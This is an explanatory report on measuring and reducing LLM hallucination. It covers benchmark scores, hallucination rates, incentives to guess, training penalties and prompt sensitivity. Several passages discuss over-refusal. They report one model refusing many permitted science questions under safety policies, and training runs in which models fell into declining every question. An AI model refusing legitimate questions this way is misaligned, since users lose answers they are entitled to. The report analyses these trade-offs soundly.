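The best model also depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. The overall ranking would have misled someone choosing a model for medical questions.

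### How the best score rose from 4.8 to 54

The table shows how the highest net score changed over the test's first year. The value for Claude Fable 5 is calculated from its accuracy and hallucination rate.

| Date | Leading model | Net score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 | 1 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 1 |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | 1 |
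| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | About 43 | 1 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 1 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 1.1 |

A model's score can rise because it answers more questions correctly or because it declines more often instead of answering wrongly, and both happened during the year. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead mainly through higher accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, its accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's 39%. An accuracy of about 53% and a score of 13 imply that it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly.

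Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor by guessing less. It wasn't among the three most accurate models on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in April 2026, whose accuracies were 57, 56 and 56%. Its net score was 33, so it can't have answered more than about 23% of the questions wrongly. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model but had a net score of only 20, which implies that 37% of its responses were wrong. A reasoning version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. Reasoning evidently doesn't prevent a model from declining to answer, at least when the problem is missing knowledge and not a flawed question.

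Claude Fable 5 set the next record, again through knowledge: Artificial Analysis (2026) credited the model's accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. The score reflects two models, because Claude Opus 4.8 took over as a fallback on 9% of the questions. By early September, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, a gap too small to mean much.

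The last step in the table involves a new version of the test, 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models, along with 600 it had already published, then added new ones and corrected others. It warns against comparing scores across the two versions. Most models score lower on the new set, although Claude Fable 5.1 went from 43 to 46. Because the questions changed, the rise from 44 to 54 is not a measured gain of 10 points, but an easier test can't explain it either.

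Scores within version 1 aren't perfectly comparable either. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several tests, including this one, and reported that better grading had raised scores slightly, but a slight increase can't explain a rise from 4.8 to the forties.

### Two ways to get a high score

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model answered 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or partially answered the other 10%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, was therefore 22 out of 32, or about 69%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be from about 65% to 73%.

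For Gemini 4 Carbon, the leaderboard's summary gives a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If *A* is the accuracy, *H* the hallucination rate and *N* the net score, all as fractions, then *N* = *A* − *H*(1 − *A*), and so

*A* = (*N* + *H*) / (1 + *H*) = 0.65 / 1.11 = 0.59.

The model answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. An asterisk in the next table marks a figure derived this way. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

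| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22%* | 10%* | 69%* | 46 | 76%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59%* | 5%* | 37%* | 11% | 54 | 93%* |

Results from the older question set support the first profile. On that set, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These figures imply that 23.8% of its responses were wrong and that its net score was 43, matching the published score.

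Claude Fable 5.1 resembles the hypothetical model B, while Gemini 4 Carbon resembles the more cautious model A. Under the same scoring, Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.54 of the credit for a right one. The leaderboard uses a penalty equal to that credit.

### What a low hallucination rate can hide

The hallucination rate measures how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining or getting it partly right. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for that model, which is easy to misread as the share of all its answers that were wrong.

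The launch results show that a model can have a much lower hallucination rate without giving more reliable answers. GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined much more often and was wrong on about 22% of all the questions, compared with about 49% for GPT-5. But when the models did answer, GPT-5 was right 44% of the time and Claude 4.5 Haiku 42%.

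A model can get a very low hallucination rate while answering almost no questions correctly. If a model declines 98 questions out of 100, gets one right and gets one wrong, its hallucination rate is 1%, because it gave a wrong answer to 1 of the 99 questions it didn't get right. Yet half of its answers are false and its net score is zero. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. It must have declined, or answered only partially, nearly all the questions it didn't get right, and a model of that size probably got few questions right.

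If two models give the same number of wrong answers, the one that gets more questions right has the higher hallucination rate. Suppose each model answers 10 of 100 questions wrongly. If one gets 80 right, its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 20 it didn't get right, or 50%. If the other gets 20 right, its rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the November leaderboard, at 4%. It isn't among the three models with the highest net scores, so its net score can't be above 46 and its accuracy must be below 50%. It therefore declined or only partially answered at least about half of the questions. This isn't a fault if it would otherwise have guessed, but the 4% rate doesn't show how often it happened.

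Artificial Analysis also uses the hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index, a combined ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. A model that declined every question would score zero for accuracy but receive the full 5% for its hallucination rate.

None of these figures measure how often models make things up in ordinary use. The company tested the questions on leading models and kept a set hard enough to challenge them. People often ask easier questions, and they don't usually say first that they would prefer no answer to a wrong one.

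### Declining too often

A cautious model can also withhold answers that its users need, but AbstentionBench found little of this. On most datasets, precision was close to 100% for most models, so nearly all the questions they declined were ones they should have declined.

However, precision depends heavily on how common unanswerable questions are. A model that declines 60% of unanswerable questions and 3% of answerable ones would have a precision of 95% on a test with equal numbers of each. If only one question in 50 were unanswerable, the model would rightly decline 1.2% of all questions and wrongly decline 2.9%, so its precision would drop to 29%. Most of the refusals its users see would then be mistakes, even though its behavior had not changed. For everyday use, the share of answerable questions that a model declines is more informative than its precision.

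Over-abstention is harder to detect when it involves gaps in knowledge. When a model declines a question on AA-Omniscience, the result doesn't show whether it would have answered correctly. Researchers could find out by asking again and insisting on an answer. The two profiles above give only a rough idea. Claude Fable 5.1 has about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon. If Gemini 4 Carbon made the same extra attempts with the same success, about 35% of them would be right. Its net score would fall, so its caution is justified under that scoring, even though it would leave users without some correct answers.

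Some models decline questions for reasons other than not knowing the answer. Claude Fable 5 refuses certain questions in areas such as science because of Anthropic's safety policies, and an optional setting passes them to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI ran its tests with this fallback and then counted the refusals as failures. With refusals counted as failures, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Its score on the company's overall index fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%. A chemistry or biology student would therefore have a very different experience of the model than the overall score would lead them to expect.

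## Why do models guess, and can training stop it?

Models of similar ability can differ greatly in how often they decline to answer, so guessing must depend partly on how developers train them. Adam Tauman Kalai and three co-authors offer the best-known explanation in *Why language models hallucinate*, a September 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They argue that learning to predict text leads a base model to produce falsehoods about rare facts, and that most tests then give higher scores to models that guess than to models that admit ignorance.

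### Rare facts and text prediction

A base model learns to produce text that resembles its training text. The OpenAI team compares this with a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can do the simpler task after a fashion: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above some cutoff. If this method often misjudges statements, the model must also produce many false ones:

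error rate ≥ 2 · (misjudgment rate) − |V| / |E| − δ.

The misjudgment rate is calculated on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often statements above the cutoff occur in the training text and how often the model produces them. Pre-training keeps δ small, since a model with a large gap could predict its training text better just by scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down.

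Models rarely misjudge facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but they can't work out a birthday they have never seen because birthdays have no pattern.

To estimate how many facts a model has never seen, the team uses a method of Alan Turing's. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Turing's estimate is that the next such statement has a 20% chance of being about somebody new. Facts seen once therefore indicate how many facts are missing altogether. If *s* is their share and *N* is the number of training examples, then with at least 99% probability

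error rate ≥ *s* − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ.

If *s* is 20%, there are 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, and the gap δ is zero, the model must give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. With a million examples, that minimum drops to about 8%. The proof assumes that the training text is true, that the facts are random and that each question comes up as often as it does in training. Errors in real training text would make the model wrong more often.

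Some errors on questions that people find easy probably come from how a model processes text rather than from missing facts. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word in four pieces (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

### Why ordinary tests favor a guess

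Post-training could teach a model to decline when it lacks a fact, but ordinary scoring rewards guessing. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than declining whenever *p* is above zero. For example, guessing a random date for someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

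The OpenAI team reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, but under its instructions a passable reply with invented details may still score higher than an admission of ignorance.

In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, o4-mini gave two more right answers per 100 questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but also 49 more wrong ones. A ranking by accuracy would still put o4-mini ahead. This doesn't prove that such rankings caused o4-mini to guess, since the two models also differ in other ways. Reasoning training alone doesn't explain its behavior either, because the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*.

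### A penalty for wrong answers

The OpenAI team's proposal is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the test's instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and declining earns zero. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t* / (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.)

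The table shows how the rule would change the value of an answer with a 60% or 80% chance of being right. The last two columns apply the rule to the SimpleQA results, in points per 100 questions.

| Threshold | Penalty | Answer with 60% chance | Answer with 80% chance | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −4 | −51 |
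| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −56 | −201 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | −212 | −651 |

The more cautious model scores higher at all three thresholds above zero, but it would score even higher if it declined every question. Neither model was told about any penalty, so a fair test would have to state the penalty first.

The researchers want developers to add the rule to the tests they already use, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench. A separate test of hallucination would have little effect if all the prominent rankings still rewarded guesses. They also argue that one model could be the best at every threshold if the instructions state the threshold, because the model could adjust its caution to the test.

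Current models may not adjust that way. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, and the rate of wrong answers hardly changed as the penalty rose. With 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of 25 for a wrong one, a model that is wrong 10% of the time and never declines would average −1.6 points per question.

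Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override what training has rewarded. Overconfidence could also explain the result, because a model that puts its chance of being right at 99.9% should answer even when the penalty for an error is 100 points. Instructions can help in other cases, since a system prompt made models decline more often on AbstentionBench's flawed questions.

### Objections to the incentive argument

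*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that scoring encourages guessing, but argues that this adds to a baseline of errors that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee. The OpenAI paper counters such claims by pointing out that a system with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never make anything up. That system would be of little use outside its database, however. The two positions are compatible if the baseline applies only to models that people expect to attempt almost anything.

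Under the paper's formula, a model that avoids these errors must have a large δ, meaning that its output no longer matches its training text. But its stated confidence can still match how often it is right, which is the kind of calibration that matters to users.

The OpenAI team argues that web search doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. They concede that three categories (correct, wrong and abstaining) are too few. A biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just like one that is wrong throughout, and the categories leave out hedged answers and questions back to the user.

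The step from tests to training is the weakest part of the argument. OpenAI acknowledges in its article that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They influence which models developers choose to build, and the paper includes no experiment measuring how strong that influence is. However, later experiments that change only the training reward, discussed below, show that rewarding accuracy alone can make models stop declining to answer altogether.

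### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

A model might also guess because it doesn't notice that anything is wrong. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using mathematics problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact. One problem uses an operation, ⊗, without defining it. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

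The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they invented the missing fact and used it to solve the problem. At other times they repeated themselves, often noting the flaw and then starting again, until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circling cases, the model replied "I don't know" at least once. They also asked it to explain why the problem had no solution, and its explanations were often correct. Neither result is conclusive, because a long attempt offers many chances to produce "I don't know" once, and asking why a problem is unanswerable tells the model that it is.

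The second experiment avoids leading questions. The researchers trained probes on the models' activations during reasoning, using 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most could tell the two kinds apart more than 80% of the time. But because the probes read activations from throughout the reasoning, they may partly detect doubts the model has already written down.

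In the failed attempts, the models gave "I don't know" a lower probability than in the successful ones and produced it at fewer stopping points. This signal of doubt was too weak to end the reasoning. To strengthen it, Liu and colleagues ran the probe while the model was working. When the probe indicated an unsolvable problem, they inserted a strict instruction not to assume missing facts and encouraged the model to stop early. The next table shows the results on 284 unsolvable and 284 solvable problems.

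| Model | Unsolvable: declined, before | Unsolvable: declined, after | Solvable: correct, before | Solvable: correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

The models lost at most about 2.5 points of accuracy on solvable problems. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, stopping early without the instruction raised the share of problems it declined to answer to only 26% and made invented answers more common. The instruction without early stopping raised that share to 43%. The main comparisons don't include a test that gives the same instruction on every problem without a probe, so it's hard to say how much the probe contributes.

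These results make it unlikely that the models couldn't detect the flaw. They fit the incentive argument, because rewarding correct final answers doesn't train a model to refuse when it is uncertain. But Liu and colleagues didn't compare models before and after such training, so they haven't shown that the training is the cause.

### Training on examples of declining

The simplest training remedy is to show a model examples of "I don't know". Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of R-Tuning, one such method, in *TruthRL*. They sampled 256 replies to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". Developers have to repeat this for every model, since each has different gaps in its knowledge.

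This is a very low standard for knowledge. If the model gets a question right 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of at least one correct answer in 256 tries, so training will usually teach the model to answer that question.

Wei and colleagues compared R-Tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One version gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Another gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B without search, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The last two columns are calculated from the other two.

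| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32% | 53% | 15% | 38% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| R-Tuning | 20% | 34% | 47% | 37% |
| Reinforcement, declining scored as an error | 37% | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| Reinforcement, declining scored as zero | 31% | 21% | 49% | 60% |

R-Tuning reduced wrong answers by more than a third, but it reduced right answers by about the same proportion. The remaining answers were no more likely to be right than before, so the model had learned to decline more often but not to pick out the questions it would get wrong. R-Tuning worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of answers that were right rose from 27% to 46%, but the model still gave fewer than half as many right answers as before.

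### Penalizing wrong answers in training

The last two rows of the table are the best evidence for the incentive argument because they use the same model and method and differ only in the reward for declining. The model stopped declining when that scored the same as an error, and declined about half the questions when it scored zero.

The training method compares several replies to the same question and favors those that score above the group's average. If declining and a wrong answer both score −1, the method favors neither over the other. With the three-way reward, declining scores above average whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones, which applies the scoring rule's 50% threshold during training. For example, a group with one right answer, three wrong ones and one "I don't know" averages −0.4, so declining, which scores 0, is above average.

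Compared with the untrained model, the model trained with the three-way reward gave one fewer right answer and 33 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Compared with the model that had learned in training to answer everything, it gave six fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones. A developer who ranks models by accuracy would still choose the model that answers everything, because it gives the most right answers.

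Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition mathematics and varied the penalty, λ. A model should decline when its chance of being right is below λ/(1 + λ), which is equivalent to the OpenAI rule. The share correct at a penalty of 10 is calculated from the other two figures.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 89% | 11.4% | Almost none |
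| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 is a good choice because it removes about five wrong answers for each right answer lost. Raising it to 10 removes another 3.5 wrong answers per 100 questions but loses about 25 right ones, or seven for each error avoided. That is worthwhile only if an error does the user more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

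A high penalty can also ruin the training. The same researchers trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 10, the model at one point declined 97% of the easy puzzles but later recovered. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap". Early in training most attempts are wrong, so declining scores better than trying. Once every reply in a group is "I don't know", all the scores are equal and the model has nothing more to learn from. *KARL* proposes rewards that take account of what the model knows, instead of fixed rewards.

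Rewarding a model for declining to answer has much the same effect as penalizing its errors. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In the same study, first training the models on examples of declining could help them recognize more questions they should decline, if applied carefully.

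### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can teach a model to state how likely it is to be right and let the user decide whether to rely on the answer, instead of teaching the model when to decline. One way is to subtract from the ordinary reward the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The average penalty is always smallest when the stated confidence matches the model's actual chance of being right. For example, a model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.21 points on average if it states 30%, but 0.57 if it states 90%.

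This should let one model serve both cautious and bold users, each with their own cutoff. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their penalized models with one trained in a similar way to state its confidence. The two approaches did equally well when the scoring didn't penalize errors, but the penalized models scored higher when it did, especially when the penalty was high. A model trained for a particular penalty has an obvious advantage at that penalty, and Mohamadi and colleagues were testing their own method.

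### Outside checks on an answer

A checker can help when it has something the model lacks, such as documents, a calculator or tests for a program. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a checker during training, with a reward that draws on retrieved documents. For short questions, a reply earns 1 if it is correct or openly uncertain and 0 if it is wrong. Qwen3-8B rarely declined to answer before this training. Afterwards, it declined 55% of the factual questions in PopQA and 28% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

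The reward by itself would favor declining every question, because "I don't know" always earns full marks. The researchers explain that the model keeps its confident right answers because doing so changes its original behavior least. The balance between caution and usefulness therefore depends on how strongly the training keeps the model close to its original behavior.

A checker can also reject answers when the model is in use. Suppose a model gets 80 questions right and 20 wrong, and a checker rejects three quarters of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. The user then sees 72 right answers and five wrong ones. Whether losing eight right answers is acceptable depends on how much harm the 15 rejected wrong answers would have done.

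Giving a model documents without any check or penalty may not reduce its errors. When Wei and colleagues gave the untrained Llama model retrieved documents, its right answers rose from 32% to 38%, but its wrong answers stayed at about 54% because it declined less often. With both documents and the three-way reward, it got 44% right and 19% wrong.

### Transfer to new tasks and recovery of lost answers

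The gains from these remedies carry over to closely related questions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on one set of medical exam questions and found the same trade-off between errors and declined questions on another set that the models hadn't seen. Liu and colleagues also tried their probe method on simpler word problems. The share of unsolvable problems that the models declined rose by 7 to 30 points, while accuracy on the rest fell by no more than two points. Each test stays within one subject, so neither shows whether a model that has learned to decline obscure trivia would also ask for a dog's weight before calculating a dose.

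Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated. It became more cautious as the penalty rose, but only weakly, and it didn't match the models trained for a single penalty. For now, a developer who wants several levels of caution would do better with a separate model for each.

Using several models in sequence can also recover some of the lost answers. In the mathematics experiment, the researchers gave each question to the most cautious model first and passed it to a less cautious one whenever the answer was "I don't know". The sequence got 90% right, slightly more than the model trained without a penalty, and took an average of 1.6 attempts per question. However, the last model in the sequence almost never declines to answer, so most of the remaining 10% reach the user as wrong answers. Stopping the sequence earlier, or sending the last few questions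 to a person, would avoid those errors but would leave some questions unanswered.

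## How much does the wording of a prompt change the result?

Training can make a model more willing to decline, but the model may still decline a question in one wording and answer it in another. Estimates of how much wording matters range from a few percentage points to more than 70, partly because researchers change different things about the prompt and measure the effects differently.

### What changes between two prompts

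A paraphrase changes the words or grammar but keeps the meaning. In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) varied one feature at a time across 550 handwritten prompts. They turned "Do you find this movie review positive?" into an order, a statement, a past-tense question and a question about a "critique" instead of a "review". Some versions are imperfect paraphrases. "Must you find this movie review positive?" is an odd question that few people would take to mean the same as the original.

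A formatting change keeps a prompt's words but changes details such as capitalization, spacing or the mark that separates a question from its answer options.

Changing the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, or of the worked examples that some prompts include before the question, can change a model's answer. Some models favor a particular letter or position, so moving the right answer from B to D can make them get the question wrong. Leidinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which models overused labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end. For example, if the last few sample reviews in a prompt are all labeled negative, such a model is more likely to label the next review negative.

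A model can give different answers to an identical prompt. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, describe two causes. Many services pick each word partly at random, and even when this randomness is turned down, the chips that run the model can compute slightly different probabilities each time. Barrie and colleagues therefore run one prompt 30 times on the same texts to measure how much the answers vary, and measure the effect of paraphrasing separately. Without this baseline, a researcher who rewords a question and gets a new answer can't tell whether the old wording would have produced it too.

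### Three ways to measure sensitivity

The simplest measure is the best-to-worst spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst wordings. It tends to grow as researchers try more wordings. It can also miss instability completely, because two wordings can have the same accuracy but get different questions right.

Measures of answer stability compare results question by question. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses one such measure, PromptSensiScore, as a reference. The score is the share of pairs of wordings in which one wording gives a right answer and the other a wrong one, averaged over all questions.

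The strictest measure gives credit for a question only if the model succeeds under every wording. If *k* wordings each succeed with probability *p* and the results are independent, then

P(all succeed) = *p*^*k*.

If ten wordings each succeed 90% of the time and their results are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The results are rarely independent, so the score depends on whether the wordings fail on the same questions. In each row of the next table, an invented model gets 90% of the questions right under each of ten wordings.

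| Where the failures fall | Best-to-worst spread | Pairs of wordings with different outcomes | Right under all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same tenth of the questions every time | 0 points | 0% | 90% |
| Independently | About 0 points | 18% | 35% |
| On every question, under exactly one wording | 0 points | 20% | 0% |

The spread is the same in all three rows, although the model in the first row is perfectly stable. The share of mismatched pairs is nearly the same in the last two rows, but the strictest score falls from 35% to zero. A model can score low on that measure even if it is right nine times in ten however the user phrases the question.

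Some tasks have no answer key, for example when a researcher asks a model to label tweets as populist or not. Barrie and colleagues measure stability there with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that social scientists use to check agreement between human coders:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Suppose a model labels one tweet in ten as populist under each of two wordings, but picks the tweets at random. The labels will agree 82% of the time, mostly because most tweets are labeled "not populist" under both wordings, and alpha will be about zero. The stability indicator in the 2024 *Nature* study handles chance agreement in a similar way.

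### Early results

The best-known figures come from three 2024 studies reviewed in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam. Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as separators, capitals and spacing. The largest gap they found between equivalent formats was 76 accuracy points, though this was not typical. Mizrahi and colleagues ran 6.5 million test instances on 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking. A leaderboard that uses a single prompt can therefore rank one model above another just because the prompt suits it better.

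Cao and colleagues reported a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, whose worst result was 9.4%. According to *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), this study looked at the worst performance across equivalent versions of each query. Because the worst wording was chosen separately for each query, the figure is closer to the strictest measure above than to an ordinary spread. Every single phrasing may have scored above 9.4% overall.

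Leidinger and colleagues found less extreme differences. They tested five models from Meta, released in 2022 and 2023, and averaged the accuracy for each group of prompts. OPT 30B judged short movie reviews with 82% accuracy when the prompts used "may" and 66% when they used "might". The instruction-trained version of the model stayed between 92% and 93% whichever of seven modal verbs the prompt used. But on a second set of movie reviews, it scored 90% with present-tense prompts and 96% with past-tense ones, even though its instruction training had included that dataset.

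Contrary to expectations, whether a prompt's words were short, common or unambiguous did not generally explain how well it worked. Nor did perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to the model. Prompts that worked well on one dataset or model often worked poorly on another, so there was no general recipe for good wording.

### Ten versions of the same request

Dong and colleagues ran the broadest study of newer models, covering 20 proprietary and 26 open-weight ones from 2025 and earlier. They started with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or using no commas. They had a language model write nine variants of each request.

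Three variants rephrase the prompt. Three add a compatible requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs, which the program ignores when scoring. The other three change the requirement or the task, for example by asking for "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400". Strictly speaking, only the rephrasings test sensitivity to wording. The other six test whether a model that can do one task can also do a closely related one.

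The table shows the share of requests for which a model succeeded on every version listed. When a version changed a requirement, the program checked the reply against the changed requirement.

| Model | Original only | With three rephrasings | With three added requirements | With three altered tasks | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
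| GPT-3.5-turbo (November 2023) | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5's score drops 17.5 points between the original requests and all ten versions, but only 5.5 points when the variants are rephrasings. The weaker models drop 13 to 17 points from rephrasing alone. Wording therefore still affects a strong 2025 model, though much less than the overall drop suggests.

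GPT-5's failures also tend to fall on the same requests. If it had an independent 95.9% chance of succeeding on each version, it would succeed on all ten versions of 66% of the requests, but it actually did so for 78%. The same calculation for Llama 3.3 70B gives 44%, while the actual figure is 71%. Both models evidently have trouble with several versions of some requests and no trouble with most requests.

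Models also differ widely in how consistently they keep to word limits. The last column of the next table again shows the result expected if failures were independent.

| Model | Accuracy on word limits | All ten versions succeed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 88% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 70% | 40% |
| Kimi K2 | 88% | 54% | 27% |
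| GPT-4.1 | 85% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 40% | 16% |

Qwen3-32B has an accuracy of 83%, but its score falls to 40% when it must succeed all ten times. If its successes were independent of one another, the strict score would be 16%. The ten-success requirement also widens the gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B from 13 points to 48. Someone who sends a single request will notice the smaller gap, but a company that sends the same kind of request thousands of times, in whatever words its customers choose, has more reason to care about the larger one.

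Dong and colleagues suggest that word limits are difficult because a text's word count doesn't always match its token count. In a smaller experiment, they tested Qwen3-8B on 48 writing tasks with limits from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model fail many of the tasks. Any reply of up to 600 words also meets the looser limit, so the added difficulty of the altered tasks can't explain all of the failures.

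Dong and colleagues also sent the original request to four models ten times each, with random sampling turned on, and counted how often all ten attempts succeeded.

| Model | One attempt | All ten repeats succeed | All ten versions succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

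Rerunning the same prompt is enough to lower the three Qwen models' scores by 17 to 20 points. The variants cause a larger drop, even though the researchers ran them without random sampling. Because the settings differ, subtracting one drop from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of changing the request. Users of a service that samples its replies face both kinds of variation at once.

The models' ranking also changes under the strict score. Gemma 3 27B ranks 17th among the open-weight models by accuracy but seventh when all ten versions must succeed. Training seems to matter as well as size, since Llama 3.3 70B scores 71% on all ten versions, while its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B, scores 57%.

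### Measuring sensitivity inside the model

Two wordings of a question can produce the same answer for different reasons. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how rewording a question affects the way a model combines the words in it. They tested 50 models from six families, all open-weight.

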